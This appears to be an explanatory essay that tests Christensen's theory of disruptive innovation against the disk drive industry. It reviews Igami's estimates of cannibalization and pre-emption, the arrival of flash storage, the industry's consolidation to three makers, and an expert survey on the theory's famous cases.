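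Other young American firms followed, including MiniScribe, Micropolis and Conner. IBM, Burroughs, Hewlett-Packard, Memorex and Digital kept making their drives in the United States and Europe. McKendrick, Doner and Haggard, whom Igami quotes, write that the newcomers drove all of these leaders except IBM out of the industry. By 1995, Southeast Asia produced more than 70% of the world's drives and the United States produced 5%.

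Igami, who had earlier modelled why incumbents adopted smaller drives late, came to think that moving production abroad affected the industry more than the succession of drive sizes did. Igami (2013), in *Offshoring as Process Innovation*, a preliminary draft, compared major firms between 1976 and 1998. Those with plants abroad left the industry at a lower rate and produced at least twice as many drives each as those without. A firm's output also jumped when it began producing abroad, which suggests to him that the move gave firms an advantage, and not just that large firms were more likely to move. The jump is not conclusive evidence of this, because a firm that has just won big orders has good reason to open a cheap plant, and the orders could explain the rise in output.

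Western Digital's accounts are roughly consistent with the savings Igami estimated from his model, a gain in profit margins of 4 to 6 percentage points. The company's gross margin rose from 14.9% in 1993 to 20.6% in 1994, the year it opened its main factory in Singapore, and was 18.5% in 1995. This is limited evidence because it covers one company over three years, and accounting profits depend partly on when a firm chooses to record its costs.

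Conner and Seagate both built their drives in Singapore, so cheap labour cannot explain why Conner beat Seagate to the laptop makers. It may well explain why both firms outlasted older and richer companies. If so, some companies that seem to have failed because of smaller drives actually failed because they did not cut costs.

The two explanations overlap, however. McKendrick and his co-authors say that Seagate looked for cheap production because buyers of desktop drives were extremely sensitive to price. Christensen would call this the influence of Seagate's value network. A firm selling fewer and more expensive drives to mainframe makers presumably had less reason to move production. To separate the effects, researchers would have to compare firms that sold the same size of drive to similar customers but made them in different places.

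### Inherited knowledge and technical skill

Some of the successful entrants also had founders who had already started or run disk drive companies. Finis Conner helped start Shugart Associates and Seagate, then briefly ran Computer Memories, which was already producing in Singapore. He went on to found Conner Peripherals and set up low-cost production in Singapore almost immediately. Syed Iftikar, another of Seagate's founders, left in 1982 to start SyQuest and soon announced that it too would assemble drives in Singapore.

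Rajshree Agarwal, Raj Echambadi, April Franco and MB Sarkar took up this idea in *Knowledge Transfer through Inheritance*, a 2004 paper on how companies founded by former employees of established firms form, develop and survive. If founders carry an incumbent's knowledge with them, Conner succeeded partly because of experience gained at Seagate. That would fit King and Tucci's finding that experience was valuable in new markets. It would not make Seagate's decision any better, because Seagate's shareholders did not own what its departing founder knew. The careers of two founders show that founders could bring knowledge to a new firm, but not how much it improved the firm's chances.

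In *Swift and Smart*, the same four researchers tested the value of moving early. They followed the industry from 1977 to 1997 and called a firm a pioneer if it sold a new size of drive in that size's first year. New entrants pioneered 11 times and incumbents 10 times. This is some evidence against the idea that established firms leave new markets to outsiders, although the count gives a tiny early sale the same weight as a serious commitment.

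Franco and colleagues measured a firm's technical skill by comparing the storage density of its best drive with that of the best drive of the same size on the market. A score of 1 meant that the firm matched the leader, and the average score was 0.38. They then used 1,199 yearly observations to estimate each firm's chance of surviving another year, adjusting for the firm's age, sales and number of products.

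Pioneering new drive sizes had no significant effect on survival by itself. It reduced the estimated chance of survival for firms with a technical skill score below about 0.33 and increased it for firms with higher scores. A technically strong firm with a score of 0.64 that had pioneered half of the new sizes open to it had an estimated 99% chance of surviving the year. Overall, incumbents from an earlier size were not significantly more or less likely to survive, but among pioneers, they did better than newcomers.

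Franco and colleagues counted a firm as surviving if it stayed in the data without failing, and they did not treat an acquisition as a failure. That is sensible when a buyer pays well for a healthy company, but it makes survival easier to achieve than under Christensen's method, which included firms that had been sold in the count of failures.

The results are mixed for Christensen's account. Better technology did not significantly protect firms that never left their original drive size, which is roughly what he would expect of companies with good engineers whose customers didn't want the new sizes. But incumbents that entered a new size after its first year were somewhat more likely to survive than those that never entered, although this estimate was only weakly significant. Many established firms may therefore have been able to recover from entering late.

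## Why did established makers adopt smaller drives late?

Established makers that moved to a smaller drive usually did so after the entrants. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) measured this delay for the major firms across all the moves from 14-inch down to 2.5-inch drives. Only about half of the incumbents ever shipped the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

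This comparison is biased in favor of entrants, because a firm counts as an incumbent whether or not it took any interest in the new size, while an entrant appears in the records only after it has announced or shipped a drive. To allow for this, Igami treated every new firm as a possible entrant from the year the industry agreed on the new size, even if the firm did not exist yet. That makes entrants look slower, because every year before their first shipment counts as a year without a launch. Even so, incumbents were half as likely as entrants to launch in a given year, after adjusting for factors such as a firm's home region and type of business. The data still exclude new firms that never announced a drive, so the true gap may be smaller.

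Christensen attributed the delay to the influence of existing customers. An older explanation from economics starts with how much profit each firm would gain by launching a smaller drive.

### Three forces on an incumbent

Cannibalization is the profit a firm loses on its old products when it launches a new one. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described how this loss gives an established firm less incentive to innovate than an entrant, which has no old profits to lose. This is called the replacement effect.

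Suppose an incumbent earns 10 from its old drives. If it launches a smaller drive, it will earn 12 from the new drive, but its profit from the old ones will fall to 6 because some customers will switch. Its total will rise from 10 to 18, a gain of 8. An entrant with the same drive would gain 12. If a launch costs 9, the entrant launches and the incumbent does not, even though their engineers and sales forecasts are equally good.

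This calculation assumes that the incumbent will keep earning 10 if it does nothing. That is no longer true once an entrant can launch. Suppose the entrant's drive would also cut the incumbent's old profit to 6, and that if both firms launched, competition would leave each of them only 5 from the new drive. After launch costs, the firms would have:

| Who launches | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
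| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Incumbent only | 9 | 0 |
| Entrant only | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | −4 |

The incumbent would prefer that nobody launch. But if it expects the entrant to launch, it does better by launching first, because it ends up with 9 instead of 6 and the entrant would lose money by following. Economists call this pre-emption. If the entrant launches first, the incumbent keeps 6 by staying out and only 2 by following, so it stays out. The same incumbent, with the same customers and profits, might therefore launch early or never, depending on what it expects its rival to do.

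The third force is any difference in launch costs between the incumbent and the entrant, which can make the incumbent more or less likely to launch. If the incumbent could launch for 7 because it already had factories and trained engineers, it would do so even without a rival. If bureaucracy raised its cost to 13, it would not launch even to keep the entrant out. In 1934 the economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that firms became less efficient at innovation as they grew larger and older, but by 1942 he saw advantages in the research they had accumulated.

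### How Igami estimated the forces

Nobody can observe these incentives directly, and they affect each other. Igami (2011), an early draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, argued that separating them therefore required a model of the industry. Igami built one, found the launch costs that best fitted what firms had done, and then simulated the industry's history with one force removed at a time. The published version, Igami (2017), attributes at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants to cannibalization. The 2013 draft put the share at 51%, and the detailed figures below are from that draft.

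Igami studied only the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. He chose it because the two sizes competed directly for use in desktop computers, while the other sizes mostly went into different kinds of machine. His model includes 11 incumbents and 14 potential entrants.

He began with demand, to find out how readily buyers would switch between the sizes. His equation compares a drive's market share with that of removable drives and other storage devices:

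log (drive's share ÷ other storage's share) = −3.28 × price + 0.91 if the drive is 3.5-inch + 1.20 × log capacity + other influences

Igami estimated that raising a drive's price by $100 lowers its share relative to other storage by about 28%. A simple regression would have put the reduction at only 9%, understating buyers' sensitivity to price, because a drive that is popular for unrecorded reasons can sell well and also cost more. Igami dealt with this partly by using prices in other regions. Lower production costs reduce prices everywhere, but a change in American tastes should not affect the price in Europe.

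The next step was to infer what each drive cost to make, which the records do not show. Igami assumed Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how many drives to make and the price settles at the level where buyers take them all. A firm keeps adding drives until the last one brings in just enough extra revenue to cover its cost. That extra revenue is less than the price, because one more drive on the market slightly lowers the price of the others:

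cost of one more new drive = price of a new drive − revenue lost on the firm's other new drives − revenue lost on its old drives

The last term, cannibalization, is zero for an entrant because it has no old drives to sell. Igami knew the prices and quantities and had estimated how prices respond, so he could solve for the cost, which he assumed was the same for every firm.

He used demand and costs to calculate what a firm would earn in any year against any mix of competitors. Some firms made only old drives, some made only new ones, some made both, and a fourth group was still deciding whether to enter. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, describes the same four types in the published model. These yearly profits show how much a launch is worth and how quickly that value falls as rivals arrive.

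Igami then put the profits into a dynamic game, a model in which each firm plans ahead, taking into account what the others will do. Each year, a firm making only old drives can leave the industry, carry on or pay to launch the new size. A potential entrant can pay to enter or give up. Igami solved the game backwards from 1998, when 5.25-inch drives had almost disappeared. He used each type of firm's value in 1998 to work out its best choice in 1997, then in 1996, and so on back to 1981.

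Igami then estimated the remaining unknowns, the launch costs and the value of leaving the industry, by finding the values that made the recorded launches and exits most likely. If few incumbents launched in years when the new drives looked profitable, for example, their launch cost must have been high. He estimated that launching cost an incumbent $1.99 billion and an entrant $4.60 billion.

These figures are better read as the size of the obstacle the model needs to explain why firms held back than as actual development budgets. Compaq had invested only $30 million in Conner. The entrant's figure also includes the cost of entering the industry, which complicates the comparison with the incumbent's. In the model, a firm recovers $4.00 billion on average when it exits. Subtracting that from the entrant's cost leaves $0.60 billion, less than the incumbent's $1.99 billion. Igami accepts that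 entrants may have been better at the innovation itself.

The model reproduces the history fairly well. It has about five incumbents making both sizes at the peak, compared with seven in the data, and it matches the peak of ten entrants. It also shows the effect of pre-emption. An incumbent's estimated chance of launching in a given year rises to 37% in 1988, just before sales took off, and then drops to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and one more would have earned too little to justify the cost. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which tests a different model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, similarly concludes that if leaders of an old generation ever sell improved products in a young one, they do so early.

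### Removing one force at a time

Igami measured the gap as the difference between the percentages of incumbents and entrants that had launched by each year, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Average gap between incumbents and entrants |
|---|---|
| All three forces present | 10.3 percentage points |
| No cannibalization | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 |
| Equal launch costs | 51.7 |

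To remove cannibalization, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one that kept making old drives and one that could launch new drives without considering the effect on the first firm's business. The gap fell by about half, from 10.32 points to 5.27, which is a 49% reduction. The draft's figure of 51% seems to be the share of the gap that remained, but the discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion.

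To remove pre-emption, he had firms treat the number of rivals as beyond their influence. Incumbents then adopted smaller drives more slowly because they no longer tried to discourage others from launching them, and the gap widened by 59%.

In the cost simulation, Igami set every firm's launch cost at $3.30 billion, and at most two incumbents ever made both sizes. This is a severe test because it raises the incumbents' cost by two-thirds and also lowers the entrants' cost. Most entrants were launching anyway, so nearly all the change comes from the incumbents' higher cost. Lowering the incumbents' cost had a limited effect. When Igami simulated the government paying an incumbent's entire launch cost, the number of incumbents making both sizes peaked at eight.

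The forces interact, so their effects do not add up to 100%, and the published estimate of 57% does not imply that the remaining 43% was bureaucracy or attachment to old customers. Some of the remainder may come from the way the model treats entrants. Each potential entrant appears in a year taken from the records and must either enter or give up immediately, while an incumbent can wait. Igami modeled entrants this way because real potential entrants either entered the next year or vanished from the records, but it means that entrants in the model cannot delay entry. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper, lets the entrant choose when to enter and shows that the entrant's choice can delay or prevent the incumbent's response.

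The incumbents' cost advantage is the weaker of Igami's two main findings. It depends on how much firms valued future profits, which he had to assume because the data could not settle it. His main estimates treat a dollar next year as worth 88 cents today:

| Value today of a dollar next year | Incumbent's launch cost | Entrant's launch cost |
|---|---|---|
| 94 cents | $2.62 billion | $8.69 billion |
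| 88 cents | $1.99 billion | $4.60 billion |
| 84 cents | $1.77 billion | $2.06 billion |
| 82 cents | $1.72 billion | $1.42 billion |

At 82 cents, the entrants have the advantage instead. Lower values also fitted firms' individual choices slightly better, but Igami preferred 88 cents because lower values produced too many exits and too few launches to match the number of firms in the industry, and values close to 80 cents implied negative launch costs. He could not calculate standard errors for the launch costs, so the draft gives no measure of how precise they are.

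### Who innovates in a technology race?

Separate evidence suggests that firms with less to lose try harder to innovate. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more. The result held after he controlled for technological opportunity, limits on financing, and firms entering and leaving the industry.

Lerner's finding agrees with a model that the economist Jennifer Reinganum published in 1983. In her model, innovation takes an uncertain amount of time. A leader that speeds up its research replaces its own profitable product sooner, while a challenger has no such profit to lose. Uncertainty also gives the leader less reason to pre-empt rivals, because it may keep its current profits for years before any of them succeeds. The incumbent in the earlier example launched because it expected the entrant to arrive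 at once. If the entrant were likely to take years, the incumbent would have less reason to give up its 10 now.

Lerner studied a race for technical progress. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *is ai like disk drives*, the firm with the highest storage density could take significant market share from its competitors. The post raises the question of whether AI developers face similar payoffs, because otherwise there would be little reason to expect the same pattern.

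Lerner's result is also consistent with Christensen's finding that established firms led in thin-film heads and disks, because the firms behind the leader can be established ones. A large incumbent in third place, for example, has its own reasons to catch up. The result therefore supports the logic of the replacement effect but does not show that incumbents as a group were slow.

### Cannibalization or customers?

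Igami and Christensen explain the delay differently. Christensen rejected cannibalization as the reason for Seagate's initial delay, because Seagate could have sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers without losing any sales of its 5.25-inch drives.

Igami's model places both drive sizes in a single market, for desktop computers. Its demand equation assumes that a new drive takes buyers from the alternatives in proportion to their existing shares. So while 5.25-inch drives have most of the sales, the model implies that most buyers of a 3.5-inch drive would otherwise have bought a 5.25-inch one. That is doubtful for portable computers, which used many of Conner's early drives, so the model probably overstates cannibalization in those first years.

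Cannibalization became a more realistic concern later, when Seagate's 3.5-inch drives went mostly into desktops and must have replaced some of its older ones. Seagate had a great deal to lose, because 90% of its production was still 5.25-inch, Tech Monitor reported, at a time when IBM and Apple mainly used 3.5-inch drives in their cheaper machines. Customer demand may explain why Seagate cancelled its 3.5-inch project in 1985, and cannibalization may then have discouraged it from switching quickly.

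According to StorageNewsletter, a 3.5-inch disk held about half as much as a 5.25-inch one, and the mechanisms that could have made up the difference were too expensive. An incumbent that held back before Conner's first models may have judged correctly that the product was not good enough yet, so some of the early delay may need neither explanation.

The other changes of drive size are a better comparison because incumbents had different amounts to lose. The first 8-inch drives went into minicomputers, so a 14-inch maker would have lost few sales by launching one, yet most never did. Conner put its own sales to laptop makers at risk by launching a 2.5-inch drive, but it still followed the first entrant within about a year. Christensen's account fits both cases better than cannibalization alone does. Pre-emption or fear of losing the customers anyway could explain Conner's speed, but neither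 explains why most 14-inch makers stayed out.

King and Tucci's finding that experienced firms moved sooner fits poorly with both explanations, because a firm that had sold more old drives usually had more profit to protect and stronger ties to existing customers. Lower launch costs could outweigh either influence, so the finding does not show which of the two mattered more.

Company forecasts from the time would be stronger evidence. Managers worried about cannibalization should have forecast good sales of the new drive and then subtracted the profits they would lose on old drives, while managers guided by customers should have forecast low sales because the customers they consulted did not want the new drive. Seagate's case points to customers, since their lack of interest lowered the sales forecast. The executives' preference for new 5.25-inch models is weaker evidence, because they could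 have expected those models to earn more even without cannibalization.

Both explanations predict that an established maker would launch a new drive sooner through a separate unit, so an earlier launch would not distinguish them. Christensen would expect it because the unit can look for its own customers. In Igami's simulation, the separate unit launches earlier because it ignores the harm to the old business. The effect on the two units' combined profit would distinguish the explanations, since an early launch should raise it if the firm had overlooked a good market and lower it if the firm had been sensibly protecting its old profits.

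Igami's model cannot reveal that kind of mistake because it assumes that firms make none. Firms in the model know how demand and production costs will change through 1998, and they correctly predict what their rivals will do, apart from the effects of private shocks to each rival's costs. In 1985, Seagate's managers were guessing whether anyone would want a small drive. Igami argues that the assumption should not distort the comparison between incumbents and entrants because both have the same foresight. But Christensen claims that they saw different markets because they listened to different customers. If incumbents were too pessimistic about 3.5-inch drives, their hesitation has to appear in the model as something else, such as a higher launch cost.

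The model measures inertia in the same indirect way. Internal resistance, slow approval and engineers called away to help old customers can appear only as part of an incumbent's launch cost. That cost also reflects the incumbent's advantages, and Igami notes that technical or marketing skills could have outweighed the disadvantages of being large and old. An incumbent might therefore have suffered badly from all the problems Christensen described and still have had a lower estimated launch cost than a start-up that had to build its first factory.

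## What happened to disk drive makers when flash storage arrived?

Christensen built his theory on disk drives made up to the mid-1990s, so the industry's later history is new data for testing it. The main threat to drive makers since then has been flash memory, a kind of chip that has no moving parts and keeps its data when the power is off. A solid-state drive (SSD) combines many flash chips into a unit that can replace a computer's hard disk.

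### What the 1997 book said about flash

Christensen called flash a disruptive technology in *The Innovator's Dilemma*. He asked whether it would take over the disk drive's main markets and whether the drive makers would survive, but gave no firm answer. He was more definite about who would lead in flash, writing that firms like Quantum and Seagate were "not likely to build market-leading positions in flash memory".

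Other theories gave different forecasts. If technical skill determined which firms succeeded, Quantum, Seagate and Western Digital should have done well, because they already designed chips to control their drives. Making a flash card was also similar to making a drive. For both, a firm bought the main parts, designed a control circuit and assembled the product. If a new technology wins only when the old one stops improving quickly, drive makers were not yet at risk, because in 1995 the storage density of disks was still rising faster every year. Christensen looked at customers instead. Flash was useful in palmtop computers, cash registers and electronic cameras, but the drive makers earned their money in other markets.

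Christensen already knew part of the outcome when he made his forecast. Seagate had bought 25% of the flash company SunDisk, later renamed SanDisk, in 1993, and Quantum had entered the market with another partner. By 1995 each had less than 1% of the flash card market, and both withdrew their products that year. He was therefore forecasting that a failure he had already seen would continue, so only the years after 1996 count as a test.

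### Did flash start out worse?

In the mid-1990s flash was much worse than a disk drive on the measures that computer makers cared about most, and better on others:

| Measure | Flash compared with a disk drive, mid-1990s |
|---|---|
| Cost per megabyte | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Capacity | Too low for a notebook computer's main storage |
| Durability | Wore out after a few hundred thousand rewrites, against a few million |
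| Power use | Less than 5% as much for the same capacity |
| Ruggedness | Much better |

Even a cheap notebook computer needed about 350 MB of storage in 1995, and that much flash would have cost fifty times as much as a disk. The first buyers of flash were makers of mobile phones, heart monitors, modems and industrial robots, for whom disk drives were too big, too fragile and used too much power. Sales of flash chips for such uses rose from nothing in 1987 to $1.3 billion in 1994. Digital cameras and music players later added far more buyers. This is a good example of a new-market foothold and resembles how small disk drives started.

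SSDs for computers fit the pattern less well. They were faster than disk drives, which have to move a head into place and wait for the right part of the disk to come round. They also cost more per gigabyte, so they were not a low-end product. A bank that paid extra for an SSD to speed up its database was an existing storage customer buying better performance, which makes the SSD a sustaining innovation for that bank. The use of flash in phones and cameras probably helped SSDs later, since sales to those manufacturers helped pay for the factories that made flash cheap enough for computers. Someone looking only at the first SSDs, though, would not have recognised them as disruptive.

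Christensen also described, in a footnote, how flash might spread. Every disk drive needs a motor, a head and a case, so even the best manufacturers could not make one for less than about $120. A flash card has no such minimum because a maker can use fewer chips, so flash would become cheaper than disk for small amounts of storage first, and then for larger amounts as its price fell. Experts at the time expected a 40 MB flash card to cost about as much as a 40 MB disk drive by 1997.

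Some invented prices show why this matters more in a laptop than in a data center. Suppose a disk drive costs $40 plus $10 for each terabyte it holds, while flash has no minimum cost:

| Storage needed | Disk drive | Flash at $80 per terabyte | Flash at $40 per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 terabytes | $42.50 | $20 | $10 |
| 1 terabyte | $50 | $80 | $40 |
| 20 terabytes | $240 | $1,600 | $800 |

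When the price of flash halves, a buyer who needs one terabyte switches, but a buyer who needs 20 would still pay more than three times as much for flash as for disk. SSDs are also faster and survive being dropped, which gave laptop buyers reasons to switch before flash was as cheap as disk.

But the disk drive's minimum cost did not stay at $120. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, a draft study of mergers among drive makers, Igami and Uetake (2015) inferred production costs from prices and market shares. They estimated that a year after merging with Conner, Seagate could make an additional drive for about $116, and that a year after buying Hitachi's drive business in 2012, Western Digital could make one for about $37. These estimates are for typical drives, so they are only a rough guide to the minimum, but they suggest that flash makers had to catch up with disk drives while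 the cost of drives was also falling fast.

### Laptops and data centers

For years after the book came out, flash did little harm to drive makers' laptop business. Strong notebook sales raised shipments of 2.5-inch drives by 45% in 2005, to 77 million, according to eWeek's *Hard Drive Sales Spiral Upward*. Statista's *Hard disk drive (HDD) unit shipments worldwide by market* (2019) shows that shipments of drives for mobile computers peaked in 2011 and had fallen to about 96 million by 2018.

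Industry-wide disk drive shipments peaked at about 651 million in 2010 and had fallen 60% by 2021, according to StorageNewsletter's *HDD Shipments Perfectly Flat Y/Y in 2021 at 259 Million Units* (2022). Makers shipped 32 million drives in the third quarter of 2024, according to StorageNewsletter's *Total HDD Units Rise to 32 Million in 3Q24*. That is an annual rate of about 128 million, about a fifth of the peak.

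But the total capacity of those drives grew. The drives shipped in 2021 held 1,338 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), 31% more than the year before. The average capacity per drive rose from about 5 terabytes in 2021 to more than 10 in the third quarter of 2024. Most of this capacity goes to data centers in nearline drives, which store large amounts of data cheaply. They made up 53% of the drives Western Digital shipped that quarter and 85% of the capacity.

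Flash took some of the drive makers' business in large organisations. Shipments of 3.5-inch drives to these customers rose 12% to 59 million in 2020, while shipments of 2.5-inch drives fell 28% to 13 million, according to StorageNewsletter's *Final Results of 2020 WW HDD Market* (2021). The larger drives averaged about 11 terabytes each and the smaller ones little more than one. Buyers had generally chosen the smaller drives for speed, where flash has its greatest advantage, and the larger ones for cheap capacity, where it has the least.

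Drive makers thus lost most of the laptop market but kept most of the data center market. The theory explains the difference reasonably well. Drives had overshot the needs of laptop owners, who can have enough storage, but not those of companies that run data centers, which can use almost any amount if it is cheap. But this explanation comes after the event. In 1997, the footnote about minimum costs would have been a better guide to where flash would win first than the label "disruptive".

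### Record profits after the decline

The surviving drive makers are now doing very well. The results below come from Seagate's *Fiscal Q4 2026 Highlights* (2026) and Western Digital's *WD Reports Fiscal Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results* (2026). Both companies' 2026 financial years ended on July 3, and Western Digital's figures exclude the flash business it gave up in 2025.

| | Seagate, 2025 | Seagate, 2026 | Western Digital, 2025 | Western Digital, 2026 |
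|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.1 billion | $12.2 billion | $9.5 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Gross margin | 35.2% | 45.6% | 38.8% | 48.9% |
| Operating income | $1.9 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.5 billion |

Seagate's next quarter was better still, with revenue of $4.23 billion, up from $2.63 billion a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *Seagate Q1 Profit Climbs On Higher Revenue; Lifts Dividend* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *STX Stock Slips Despite Q1 Beat, Dividend Hike* reports that chief executive Dave Mosley told analysts customers had already reserved most of Seagate's near-term supply through 2028. He plans to meet demand by fitting more data on each drive, without making many more drives.

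Toshiba, the third survivor, is harder to judge because its accounts also cover power equipment, railways and defence. Wirth Consulting's *Revenue Growth Modest for Toshiba, but Profit and Net Income Soar* (2026) reported that data center demand helped its drive business in the year to March 2026. But IDC's *Worldwide Hard Disk Drive Market Shares, 2025* (2026) found that Toshiba lost market share to the other two.

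Seagate credits cloud data centers for its growth and expects AI to keep increasing the amount of data people store. Seagate has an interest in telling investors this, but IDC supports the first claim, also attributing the industry's growth in 2025 to the operators of very large data centers and other business customers. TrendForce's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (2026) describes disk shortages so severe in late 2025 that buyers moved orders to flash. Flash can therefore replace disks in data centers when the shortage is severe enough, so the drive makers' position depends on disks staying much cheaper.

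How well Seagate appears to have fared after flash storage arrived depends heavily on the date of the assessment. Its revenue in its 2025 financial year was about the same as in 1997, before adjusting for inflation, so at that point it would have seemed to have survived without growing. A year later it was reporting record profits, and a fall in data center construction could change the assessment again.

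### Why only three makers are left

It would be easy to blame flash for the disappearance of the other drive makers, but most of them left too early. Igami and Uetake followed the industry from 1976 to 2014, counting only firms that at some point had more than 1% of the market. They found nine left at the end of the 1990s and three by 2014. Six mergers account for the fall:

| Year | Business sold | Buyer | Combined share before | Share a year later |
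|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Quantum | Maxtor | 27.7% | 26.8% |
| 2002 | IBM | Hitachi | 17.5% | 17.4% |
| 2006 | Maxtor | Seagate | 37.7% | 35.3% |
| 2009 | Fujitsu | Toshiba | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| 2011 | Samsung | Seagate | 45.9% | 42.8% |
| 2012 | Hitachi | Western Digital | 44.5% | 44.3% |

The first four mergers came before drive shipments peaked in 2010, so falling sales cannot explain them. Igami and Uetake instead point to the rising cost of research, and people in the industry told them that many firms could not keep up with the investment. Every major maker that had left the industry since the mid-1990s had sold its business to a rival rather than closing down.

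The Seagate and Maxtor merger shows what the buyers gained. Igami and Uetake estimate that the two firms would have earned a combined $266 million in the quarter of the merger if they had stayed separate. Making Maxtor's drives at Seagate's lower cost added $49 million, further savings added $28 million, and greater control over prices added $34 million. Competitors responded by selling more, which cost the merged firm $68 million. The net gain was $43 million, and it would have been only $2 million without the further savings. These figures come from a model of competition, not the companies' accounts, but they suggest that cutting costs was the main attraction.

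Part of the surviving drive makers' profits in 2026 may come from having few competitors left. Igami and Uetake note that drive makers' margins widened considerably as the number of firms fell, and three firms can charge more during a shortage than nine could.

### Who won in flash?

Chip makers became the main suppliers of flash. The five largest had flash revenue of $21.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce. That is more than four-fifths of what Seagate and Western Digital together took in during their whole 2026 financial year. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix had half of all sales of disk drives and memory chips in the year to September 2025, according to ITCandor's *Raw storage sales grow 22% to $241b*. That share includes sales of DRAM, the working memory that loses its contents when a computer switches off.

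Christensen's forecast was right about the companies he named. Quantum sold its drive business in 2001, and Seagate never became a leader in flash. But disk drive makers that also made chips could still succeed in flash. Samsung made both disk drives and flash, and had 8.7% of the disk drive market in 2005, before it sold that business to Seagate. Toshiba also made both, and its former memory business, now called Kioxia, is one of the large flash makers. Jiji Press' *Kioxia Enjoys Record Annual Sales, Profits amid AI Demand* (2026) gives Kioxia's sales for the year to March 2026 as 2.34 trillion yen.

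Samsung and Toshiba had chip factories, and Seagate did not. Customers may also have mattered, as Christensen could argue, because Samsung and Toshiba had chip customers who wanted flash, while Seagate's customers wanted bigger disks. In 1997 Christensen treated flash as a business that a firm could enter by buying chips and assembling them. If most of the profit went to the chip makers, Seagate may have lacked the ability to compete as well as the motive, and Christensen's forecast would have come true partly for a reason he had dismissed.

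Western Digital bought SanDisk in 2016, about five years after mobile drive shipments peaked, and separated from it in February 2025. The purchase shows that an incumbent without the necessary skills could still buy them if it had kept enough of its old business to pay for them, but it did not make Western Digital the leader in flash for data centers. SanDisk sold $440 million of SSDs to business customers in the last quarter of 2025, against Kioxia's $1.16 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Global Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors Post Over 50% QoQ Revenue Growth*. Those figures date from after the separation, so they are a poor measure of how well Western Digital had managed the business.

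Christensen had suggested something closer to what Seagate did in the 1990s, when it withdrew its flash cards but kept its minority stake in SanDisk. He called this an effective way to deal with a disruptive technology. Holding a stake lets a firm's owners share in the new product's success without forcing its managers to choose between two sets of customers, but it doesn't help the firm itself become a leader in the new market.

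### Do the survivors make their own parts?

Disk drives are a mature product, yet Seagate and Western Digital make most of their own heads and disks. This doesn't fit the idea that industries turn modular as they mature, which is how Christensen and Raynor's companion claim is sometimes shortened. Toshiba relies much more on outside suppliers, which are still important. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Demand Revives HDD* (2026) lists TDK, Resonac and HOYA among the Japanese component makers that are adding capacity. The same report puts the market shares of Seagate and Western Digital at more than 40% each and Toshiba's at about 17%, down from the 21% that StorageNewsletter reported for 2021.

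This contradicts the shortened version but fits what Christensen and Raynor claimed. They tied modular products to overshoot, regardless of the industry's age, and data center customers still want more capacity in each drive. Seagate's newest drives use a laser to heat a tiny spot on the disk while the head writes to it. This requires the head and disk to be closely matched, so a firm has good reason to design them together.

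Cost could explain the same facts. A company that sells tens of millions of drives a year can afford its own head factory, while the start-ups of the 1980s bought parts because they had little choice. Those start-ups also fit poorly with the companion claim, because many of them did well with purchased components when computer makers still wanted much more capacity than a small drive could offer.

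The answer also depends on the product. A computer is modular where the drive plugs in, but the drive itself is largely integrated. Computer makers can easily swap a Seagate drive for a Western Digital one, and Peter Knight, a former senior executive at Conner and Seagate, told Igami and Uetake that drives were "a completely undifferentiated product".

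## Do industry experts think the famous cases fit the theory?

Christensen wrote that no other industry had changed as relentlessly as disk drives, so what happened there may not happen elsewhere. His books also use many other examples, from meatpacking to online bookselling. When statistical studies failed to support the theory, he replied that their measures were too blunt and that a close look at individual cases would support it. Andrew King, who had studied disk drives with Tucci, tested this claim with Baljir Baatartogtokh. For their 2015 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, they asked experts about all 77 examples in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution*.

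### The experts and the questions

Of the experts surveyed, 58% were academics, 18% were other writers of book-length histories, 10% were financial analysts and 14% had taken part in the industries themselves, according to King's 2017 essay *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. The essay puts the number of experts at 82, but the journal's editors put it at 79, as did *Deflating Disruption Theory*, an account from Tuck School of Business, where King then taught. The survey almost certainly had 79 respondents, because the percentages match 46, 14, 8 and 11 people out of 79, while no whole number of people out of 82 rounds to 58%.

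King and Baatartogtokh promised the experts anonymity and began each interview with a fixed set of questions. They named the innovation, such as email, but did not mention disruptive innovation until the end, because experts who knew which theory they were testing might have slanted their account to support or refute it.

| Element of the theory | What an expert had to confirm | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
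|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | Some firms had a significant market share, or firms were improving in performance | 53 (69%) |
| Overshoot | Performance was improving faster than most customers could absorb | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents could respond | They could have made a simpler, cheaper and still profitable product for people who were not yet customers, and no law or contract stopped them | 47 (61%) |
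| Incumbents floundered | Leading firms floundered because of the innovation, which interviewers explained could mean losing significant market share | 48 (62%) |
| All four | | 7 (9%) |

If two experts on a case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh accepted the answer that favored the theory. Some later writers have misreported the result. For example, *The University of Nowhere*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives it as 9 of 77 cases, but the correct figure is 7 of 77, or 9%.

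The cases failed to fit the theory for different reasons. Local butchers had used the same tools for decades before the big meatpackers arrived, so they had not been improving. Computer animation replaced hand drawing because drawing cost too much, not because hand drawing had become better than audiences wanted. When King and Baatartogtokh asked about overshoot in surgery, a doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" American law schools could not move fully online without losing their accreditation. Department stores carried on alongside catalogue sellers, and credit scoring helped the banks it was supposed to disrupt.

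### Why so few cases fit all four elements

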